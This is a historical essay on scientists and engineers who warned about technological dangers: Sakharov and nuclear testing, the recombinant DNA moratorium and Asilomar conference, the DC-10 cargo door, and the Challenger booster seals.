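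In a 1958 paper on the harm from nuclear testing, Sakharov estimated that each megaton (million tons of TNT) exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths or serious illnesses, spread over thousands of years, largely through radioactive carbon. By his figures, the 50 megatons that countries had already exploded would kill or seriously sicken 500,000 people. The estimate assumes that even tiny doses of radiation do harm in proportion to their size, which scientists still dispute. Unlike most warnings about the bomb, his did not depend on a war. That year Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, took Sakharov's case against new tests to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who rejected it.

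The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of officials and scientists that Soviet tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans most and would endanger the talks on a test ban and disarmament. Khrushchev answered in front of everyone at dinner. By Sakharov's account, he said that Sakharov had moved from science into politics, where he did not belong, and that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the specialists. He added that he would be a jellyfish, not the head of the government, if he listened to people like Sakharov.

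Khrushchev was entitled to weigh the political judgements in Sakharov's note for himself. But he gave only a brief answer to its claim about who would gain from testing, a subject on which Sakharov was an expert. Khrushchev pointed out that the Americans had carried out more tests and asked whether Sakharov could prove that Soviet scientists had learned more from fewer.

Sakharov went back to work. When Khrushchev asked him in August whether he had seen his mistake, Sakharov replied that his views had not changed but that he did his job and carried out orders. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb he had helped to design. It released about 50 megatons, about 2,400 times as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb, and its designers had held it to half its full power. At the rate Sakharov had estimated in 1958, an explosion of that size would claim about 500,000 victims, though this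 bomb was cleaner for its size because the designers had left out uranium.

Sakharov had suffered little for his warnings by then. He kept his post, and the government gave him another of its highest honours in 1962. He lost access to secret work only in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In memoirs dictated after his fall from power, Khrushchev called Sakharov "a crystal of morality" among Soviet scientists but defended his own decision to test.

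## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

The molecular biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 mainly had to persuade one another, whereas the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons had to persuade governments, which mostly went ahead with their plans. The biologists and their colleagues would do the experiments themselves, and no product yet depended on the results.

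To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts a stretch out of one organism's DNA with an enzyme and joins it to a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome and sometimes pass to one another. The researcher then puts the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. By the next day, one cell can become a colony of millions, all carrying the same fragment. Biologists call this cloning a gene. It gave them a practical way to get enough of a single animal gene to study, and it raised the possibility that bacteria could one day make human proteins such as insulin.

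The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. People feared that a researcher would give *E. coli* a gene from a tumour virus, a gene for a toxin, or resistance to an antibiotic, and that some of the bacteria would then leave the laboratory on someone's hands or in someone's gut. This was plausible when researchers still sucked up cultures by mouth through a plugged glass tube. The bacteria would also have to survive outside, or pass the new gene to hardier bacteria that did. The gene would then have to work in its new surroundings, make someone ill, and spread to other people. Every step had to happen, and in 1974 nobody had good figures for how likely any of them was. The South African biologist Sydney Brenner pointed out that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly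 Will*).

### From Berg's laboratory to the letter of July 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early batches of polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40 genes by putting them into *E. coli*, and in June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting the genes of a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in people, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought, and late that year he postponed the experiment.

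As a result, his laboratory lost its lead in gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows how close Mertz came to being the first person to clone a gene. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that any two pieces cut with it will readily join. She used it to make plasmids containing SV40 DNA, then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, cloned plasmid DNA carrying antibiotic resistance. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone DNA from a frog. Berg did not know about the frog experiment until Morrow had finished it, and he was upset at losing the lead.

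In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The hundred or so scientists who attended found no proof that any of the viruses under study caused human cancer, and no sign of extra cancers among people who had received the contaminated vaccine. Afterwards, according to Yi, Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them tested positive, which meant that the virus had entered their bodies, though none was ill. Ordinary laboratory practice had not kept the virus away from the people working on it, which was at least some evidence about the first step of the feared accident.

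That June, Boyer described the work with EcoRI at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, and someone in the audience remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the participants discussed them for about half an hour, then voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Singer suggested Berg as its head.

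Berg was by then hearing about other scientists who wanted plasmids so that they could do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told the magazine, according to Time's *Doomsday*. He and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974 and decided to ask for a moratorium. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published their request as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* on 26 July. Eleven people signed it, including Cohen and Boyer. They divided the experiments as follows:

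- **Defer (type 1):** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin gene or a resistance to antibiotics that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- **Defer (type 2):** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.
- **Weigh carefully:** joining any other animal DNA to a plasmid or to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria.

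The signers were wary of ordinary animal DNA because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that resemble tumour viruses. A fragment of mouse DNA might therefore carry part of a virus without anyone knowing. This danger was the same as in type 2 experiments, but less likely. Asking researchers to defer this work as well would have stopped much of what they wanted to use the technique for.

The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that following their advice would mean postponing or even abandoning worthwhile experiments. They asked for a halt only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

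Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, replied with a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop type 1 experiments he was already doing. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections in Britain, wished that the statement had been "presented less pompously". *Nature* had printed it with a word missing, so it seemed to ban research Anderson had been doing for years.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Most accounts agree, and no one seems to have documented a breach, although nobody could have checked laboratories that worked in secret. It helped that the request was narrow and temporary, and that several of the people making it had the most to gain from ignoring it.

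### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Berg had the final say on invitations. Roughly 90 of the guests were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the conference ended.

David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. Yi reports that Baltimore excluded the first because its ethical and political complications could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist active in the group Science for the People. When one of them asked him about the risks of mixing animal and bacterial DNA, Signer proposed talking about eugenics and who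 should control the research, and they did not invite him.

Three working groups had drafted rules. When the plasmid group presented a long and cautious set, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. Anderson's challenge to their competence in their own field was fair, because they knew how to join DNA but not much about how gut bacteria spread. Similarly, the Chicago physicists had made plutonium without being able to predict the power of the bomb.

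James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for the moratorium to end without the plasmid group's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. According to Cobb, Watson also heckled that they could not even measure the risks. He was right, but this supported his position only if one assumed that a risk nobody can measure is small. Brenner asked whether anyone in the room believed that the work could be done without any hazard.

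On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and that in practice this meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin explained negligence and strict liability, the second of which can make someone owe damages even after taking all reasonable care. He added that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organising committee stayed up that night to write a statement.

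The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly to Brenner's proposition that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". They argued about the details until lunch, when Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Cohen, who said he could not support wording he had not seen. The NIH's new advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

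Most of the journalists praised the scientists' restraint, but on the third day participants had received a critical open letter from Science for the People, signed by bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. The signers did not believe that their profession could regulate the work wisely alone, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later compared the organisers to arsonists who had set up their own fire brigade.

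### Matching containment to risk

The Asilomar rule was that the greater the estimated risk of an experiment, the stronger the barriers around it should be. These barriers could be physical or biological. Physical containment relied on the laboratory's cabinets, filters, air pressure and working habits. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, relied on bacteria and vectors weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory.

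The two barriers, the laboratory's containment and the weakened strain, multiply each other's effect. Suppose someone spills a millilitre of dense culture, which can hold a billion bacteria, and the laboratory contains all but one in a thousand, so a million escape. If only one bacterium in 100 million can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 0.01, or about one chance in a hundred that any survive. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but one careless technician could defeat both by using the wrong strain and mishandling it.

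The NIH guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, turned the rule into a grid of laboratory and host levels. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary lab following good basic practices, to P4, which had airlocks, sealed cabinets and exit showers. Hosts ranged from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals and people. The one-in-100-million survival rate was the standard for EK2, the middle level. Curtiss built the first bacterium to meet it, which took him far longer than people at Asilomar had expected. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

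The human insulin gene shows how the grid worked. One way to find such a gene is to cut up all the DNA from human cells, put the pieces into bacteria and look for the colony with the right one. Most of the other colonies contain unknown DNA, and one of them might hold a dormant tumour virus. The scientists at Asilomar assigned such experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals to a moderate-risk laboratory with a weakened host. The NIH was stricter about human DNA, since any virus in it would already be adapted to people. According to Yi, researchers who wanted to clone natural human insulin DNA needed a P4 laboratory, of which there were very few.

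Scientists at Boyer's university were working on the easier rat gene. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher there, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, thinking it had been cleared. The group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for several weeks before destroying them. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory in this period reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

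Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the problem in another way. It paid chemists at a Californian hospital to build an insulin gene from scratch, and bacteria carrying the artificial gene made human insulin in 1978. The guidelines did not cover this work in the same way, because a synthetic gene has no unknown virus attached. Yi treats this as avoiding regulation, and commercially it was, but it also removed the specific danger the rule was meant to contain, which a good safety rule should encourage people to do.

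### Cambridge and Congress

Despite the NIH guidelines, the dispute continued in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and scientists testified on both sides. In July the city council voted for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended, and the city manager appointed a review board of local people, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. The board included a nurse, an engineer and a nun, and its chairman was a former mayor who sold heating oil.

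The board heard scientists from both sides argue over several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, such as monitoring for escaped bacteria and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law in February and banned P4 experiments in the city.

The citizens on the Cambridge board took longer over the question than the experts at Asilomar had and reached much the same conclusion, although many scientists had feared that ordinary citizens would panic. This is useful evidence about the competence objection, which scientists were in this case making against the public. Public review also did little harm to the industry. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation around Boston made commercial biotechnology possible there, whereas most earlier accounts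 had looked only at national rules. This is plausible, because a company that knows the rules in advance can build a laboratory without worrying that the city will close it.

The scientists found regulation by Congress harder to accept. The NIH could withdraw grants from researchers who ignored its guidelines, but it could not enforce them on private companies. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, separate from the NIH, to regulate all recombinant DNA work, and Representative Paul Rogers introduced a bill that would have left regulation to the health department. Biologists lobbied hard against strict controls. Cohen, who was among the most active, publicised experiments in which bacteria joined fragments of foreign DNA inside their own cells, to show that what the public feared might already be happening in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill that autumn.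 The House tried again to pass a bill in 1978, but none became law.

By then some of the people who had started the discussion regretted it. *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes Berg's complaint to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". At a forum at the National Academy in March 1977, protesters had chanted that they would not be cloned. The organisers of Asilomar had excluded human genetic engineering to keep the discussion manageable, but many people thought it was the main issue, and rules for keeping *E. coli* in the laboratory could not calm their fears about it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of these debates in Germany and the United States, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that connected recombinant DNA with "armies of obedient slaves".

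### The patent

On 20 May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had cloned frog DNA, and that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed patents for Stanford, read the article and approached Cohen and Berg. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated but agreed, and submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June, a month before *Science* published the letter he and Boyer had signed. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium. The timing probably had nothing to do with Asilomar, because American law required filing within a year of publication and the first paper had appeared in November 1973.

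The patent lawyers asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for, and wrote to Berg about it on 23 January 1975. Cobb says Berg was horrified when he learned of the application a few weeks before the conference. By 10 February Stanford staff had met in Berg's office to discuss how it would look to file a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application or giving it to an outside foundation, but kept it.

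Berg feared that news of the patent would wreck the discussion of safety, and he did not announce it. Some people at Asilomar had heard about it. Helling asked Cohen directly, and by Helling's account Cohen refused to discuss it. But most participants voted on the future of the technique without knowing that two people there stood to be named as its inventors.

Financial interest does not explain the original warning. Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, when there was nothing to sell, and his committee decided on a moratorium a month before Reimers read the newspaper. A halt to research also did not help anyone hoping to license the technique. Financial interest is a better explanation for the vote in February 1975, because the patent gave its owners a reason to want the moratorium lifted, but it still explains little. Nearly everyone in the room wanted to get back to work, whether or not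 they had a stake in a patent, and Cohen voted against the statement that let them do so.

Berg's silence about the patent is harder to defend, because people who are asked to trust experts need to know what the experts stand to gain. He was probably right that the patent would have made the scientists look as if they were drawing up rules to get rich, but the damage this would have done to public trust was a reason to disclose it. The two universities eventually earned about $250 million from licensing the patent.

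The objection that the scientists had an interest in the outcome is stronger for the period after the conference. In April 1976 Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, and the company spent its first research money in Boyer's own university laboratory. Stanford had assured the NIH that it would use the patent to prevent misuse, and Cohen told a meeting in June 1976 that companies taking a licence would have to follow the NIH guidelines. The race to produce insulin did not support the idea that the patent would act as a safeguard.

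Besides any financial interest, the researchers wanted to keep control of their own field. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as later writing that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This helps to explain why they wrote the rules themselves and kept the discussion so narrow, but it doesn't show that they had invented the danger.

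### The missing subjects

The five Soviet scientists at Asilomar were friendly, and at the end one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had recently begun.

Berg admitted late in life that the conference had not discussed biological warfare. In an extract from her book *Biological War*, Jacobsen (2026) also quotes Baltimore, who said the scientists had believed "somewhat naively" that everyone would keep to a treaty. That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no system of inspection. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Jacobsen thinks the scientists should have discussed weapons despite the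 treaty.

The scientists at Asilomar probably should have discussed deliberate misuse, though it is hard to see what that would have achieved. The Soviet delegates could not have admitted to their country's biological weapons programme, and rules for preventing accidents would not have stopped a government that wanted dangerous bacteria. A discussion might at least have made it clear that the Asilomar rules did not cover deliberate misuse. People later cited the conference as proof that biologists had dealt with the dangers of recombinant DNA, though they had dealt only with the risk of accidents.

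The historian Susan Wright, author of *Molecular Politics*, gives a harsher account. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reprints an email in which she calls the conference "an inherently political event" that supported an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. She thinks the organisers therefore had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Her claim about the earlier decision fits the record. The signers of the 1974 letter had already asked the NIH to write guidelines, and its committee met the day after the conference closed. Her claim about the organisers' motives goes further than the evidence. With three and a half days to agree on laboratory rules, they had a good practical reason to leave out eugenics and war, whatever other reasons they may have had.

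Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and issued the guidelines, defended the process, as did LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters concedes that the guest list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but considers these minor compared with raising a safety question before anyone was harmed. He also points out that the NIH committee met in public, published its records and, from late 1978, included more people from outside science. Both men helped run the system they defended, but these facts about the committee are on record. The facts also support part of the critics' case, because the changes came after the public had demanded them.

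For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar. This time the organisers put weapons on the programme and invited activists, social scientists and many younger researchers. The participants discussed topics ranging from environmental release to mirror bacteria, but could not agree on a single statement. Instead they published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. The 1975 organisers may have been right that agreement required a narrow agenda, but Cobb, who attended, concluded from the two meetings that people should decide whether to develop a technology before large financial interests are involved.

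Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the legacy of the first conference less in its rules than in the idea that scientists can keep the public's trust by governing themselves. People who propose an Asilomar for artificial intelligence usually have this idea in mind, but the history supports it only to a limited extent. The scientists governed themselves with some success for about a year and a half, but they relied on the NIH to enforce the rules, and it took a city council and a threat from Congress to bring outsiders into the discussion.

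### Whether the warning was wrong

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard strain of *E. coli*, after decades of growth in laboratories, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interrupting sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so a random fragment of animal DNA would rarely make a working protein in *E. coli*.

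NIH scientists also tested the type 2 accident directly in a P4 laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and then fed or injected mice with the bacteria. Mice are very sensitive to polyoma, but the bacteria did not infect them. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics replied, correctly, that one virus could not represent all of them, but the experiment had addressed the fear that made Berg stop in 1971.

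The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again, much further, in the early 1980s. Singer had been one of the first to urge caution, but in early 1979 she complained that the changes were too slow and that the NIH committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. By 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. This was consistent with their earlier caution, since they had asked for restrictions until the hazards had been assessed, and by then many of them had been. Walters thinks the rules set research back by two or three years at most, and blames part of the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines.

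Fredrickson argued that anyone judging the conference should ignore that none of the feared accidents had happened. He is right about the decisions of 1974 and 1975, since nobody could have known then. The signers had claimed only that the risk was possible and that no one had measured it, and both claims were true. It was worth temporarily deferring a few kinds of experiment to find out how large the risk was.

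But his rule is too strict for judging how dangerous the experiments were. One safe year would have shown little, particularly under strict containment. Since the early 1980s, though, laboratories all over the world have routinely cloned genes with few special precautions, so precautions cannot explain why nothing went wrong. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, then with about 95 per cent confidence the chance of an accident in each is below 3/*n*. A million uneventful experiments would put it below three in a million. This estimate holds only for the kinds of experiments people actually did, and it leaves out any harm that no one traced to a laboratory. Together with the findings about *E. coli* and polyoma, the safety record makes a strong case that ordinary gene cloning was never very dangerous.

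This conclusion doesn't apply to everything in the 1974 letter. Toxins and drug-resistant infections kill people, and the later discoveries didn't change that. American researchers still need special approval to clone the gene for a very potent toxin, or to give a germ resistance it wouldn't acquire naturally to a drug that doctors need against it.

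## Engineers who warned their employers: the DC-10 cargo door and the Challenger seals

The biologists who asked for the 1974 moratorium could begin by stopping their own experiments, but an engineer in a large company rarely has that choice and has to persuade managers whose income depends on the product. Dan Applegate in 1972 and Roger Boisjoly in 1985 each told their managers which part could fail, how it would fail and that people would probably die. Both products stayed in use, and both parts failed much as the engineers had described.

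### The DC-10 door

The DC-10 was a wide-body airliner that McDonnell Douglas introduced in 1971. Most airliner cabin doors close from the inside and are larger than their frames, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards to leave more room for freight, so the pressure pushed against the latches. An electric motor drove the latches over rollers on the door frame. A baggage handler then pulled down a handle on the outside, which slid locking pins behind the latches, closed a small vent and turned off a warning light in the cockpit.

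If the latches had stopped short, the pins should have jammed against them and kept the handle from closing. But the rods between the handle and the pins could bend, so a handler who pushed hard enough could close it anyway. The door then looked locked and the cockpit light went out, although the latches were not secure. As the aircraft climbed, the pressure on the door grew until the door burst open. Air rushed out of the cargo hold while the cabin above was still pressurised, and the floor between them, which had the cables for the tail controls running through it, gave way.

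Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors already knew a cargo door had blown off during tests in 1970 when a similar failure occurred in flight. On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 with 67 people on board lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet, according to the NTSB (1973), the American accident investigation board. The floor partly collapsed and the pilots lost much of their control over the tail. They steered partly by running the engines at different power and landed at Detroit. Eleven people were hurt and nobody died.

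The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98*, sent to the FAA in July 1972, called for a lock that nobody could force shut and for vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey. According to the encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case*, a directive would have drawn attention to the fault while McDonnell Douglas was competing with Lockheed for sales. Instead, the head of the FAA made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas that the company would repair the door through service bulletins sent only to DC-10 owners.

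Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the division of General Dynamics that built the fuselage and cargo doors for McDonnell Douglas. On 27 June 1972, fifteen days after Windsor, he wrote a memorandum to his superior, J. B. Hurt. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, he complained that the door had been getting steadily less safe. McDonnell Douglas had, for example, replaced the hydraulic latches in the early plans with lighter electric ones. He forecast that cargo doors would inevitably come open within the next 20 years and expected this "to usually result in the loss of the airplane", according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. He wanted Convair's senior managers to press McDonnell Douglas to fix the floor, so that the aircraft would survive losing a door, however it came open.

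Hurt did not dispute Applegate's facts, but he feared that Convair would have to pay for much or all of the repair if it raised the problem. Its contract had a "reliance clause", which required it to tell McDonnell Douglas if it disagreed with the design philosophy, and it had not formally objected at the start. Other managers agreed with Hurt, and Convair did not pass on the warning.

Applegate was thinking about money too. He suspected that McDonnell Douglas was setting up Convair to take the blame for an accident, and he used Convair's liability as a reason to act. A repair would probably have cost the two companies less than a crash, but whichever company raised the subject first risked having to pay for the repair. It is also unclear how much a call from Convair would have achieved, since McDonnell Douglas already knew from the 1970 test and Windsor what could happen.

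On 3 March 1974, 20 months after the memorandum, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened a few minutes after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that its factory had fitted a plate to stop handlers from forcing the lock, but investigators found it missing. Three days after the crash, the FAA made the door repairs compulsory. The first of the service bulletins for these repairs, listed in an NTSB letter, is dated 30 May 1972, so McDonnell Douglas had been working on the door even before Windsor. In 1975 the FAA also ordered changes to protect the floors of wide-body airliners, the kind of repair Applegate had wanted.

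### The booster joint

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, under a contract worth an estimated $800 million. The company shipped each booster from Utah in segments, which workers in Florida stacked. The segments met at "field joints", where the rim of one fitted into a U-shaped groove in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

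At ignition, pressure inside the booster bent the joint, and the gap the O-rings had to fill widened by a few hundredths of an inch in about 0.6 seconds. A squashed O-ring had to spring back quickly enough to keep the gap closed, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol engineer, compressed an O-ring between two plates and then moved them apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when he stopped the test after ten minutes.

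The bench test did not settle the question. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) points out that the O-rings had sealed in four ground firings at 47 to 50°F, perhaps because the hot gas pushed them into place. But after a launch in January 1985 with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then, Boisjoly had found grease "blackened just like coal" behind the first seal on two joints. Hot gas had leaked past the first seal (engineers called this blow-by) and reached the backup.

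In June 1985 Thiokol found worse damage in a different joint, at the nozzle of a booster from an April flight. The first seal had never closed, and the gas had begun to erode the backup seal. On 22 July, Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the problem. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that a failure would result in "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team that would work only on the seals.

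Lund announced a team in August. But Thiokol and Marshall managers had just told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime, and waiting for a new design would have meant about two years without flights. By October one member of the team, Robert Ebeling, had so little support that he began a report with the word "HELP!"

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon preparing charts and held a teleconference that evening with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the call from participants' testimony.

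Lund recommended that NASA not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Someone on the line objected that a flight with its seals at 75°F had blow-by too. Boisjoly answered that the January 1985 flight had much more of it, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, rejected Lund's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

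Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them again and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

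In Florida, Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project for Thiokol, had been arguing for a delay while his colleagues conferred. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the conditions its motor was qualified for. None of the managers passed Thiokol's original objection to the officials who made the final decision. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

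The Rogers Commission traced the accident to a field joint in the right booster. The joint had been at about 28°F. The commission's later tests on small-scale joints suggested that Lund's limit had been about right. In the tightest joints, where the O-ring had the least room to move, the seal failed at 25°F and closed reliably without blow-by only from about 55°F.

### The argument over the charts

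Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that if they had plotted seal damage against temperature for every earlier flight, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Thiokol had sent 13 charts, but none showed this. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F, and left out the flights with no damage. Because blow-by had occurred at both temperatures, a reader could reasonably doubt that cold was the cause. NASA officials later said that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

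Tufte was right that there was a pattern. All four flights with joints below 65°F had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be (7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20), or about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a dividing line like 65°F is easy to pick after seeing the results. NASA had also raised the air pressure it used to test the joints for leaks, which made damage more likely.

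Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that the engineers did not have these temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. Tufte's damage score combined several kinds of harm to the rubber, whereas the engineers were afraid that a cold O-ring would not seal at all. The engineers had argued that a launch at 29°F would be far outside their experience, when they already knew that the joint was faulty. They had not claimed to have proved that cold caused the blow-by.

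The reply shows that Tufte was unfair to call the omission an "overriding intellectual failure", because he assumed that the engineers had data they had requested but not received. But its criticism that he mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures seems wrong, because his figures match the joint temperatures that the Rogers Commission published. The engineers could also probably have made a rough version of his graph. Past air temperatures in Florida were not secret, and McDonald had got recent launch pad temperatures by telephone that same afternoon.

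It is much less clear that a graph would have stopped the launch. *From Tog on Software Design* claims that it would have "eliminated all doubt" in the managers' minds. But Mulloy already knew that the first seal was sometimes damaged, and he was relying on the backup. A graph showing more damage in the cold would not have proved that the backup would fail. McDonald argued more simply that the motor was supposed to be qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was "asinine", since so much fuel would barely cool after hours of extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals.

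### How damage became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), traced the cause to the years before the teleconference. In her account, whenever a flight came back with unexpected damage, engineers studied it, found an explanation and decided that the risk was acceptable. That decision became the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" and argued that managers had not knowingly endangered the crew to keep to a schedule. Thiokol's engineers, including some who opposed the final launch, had taken part in the process.

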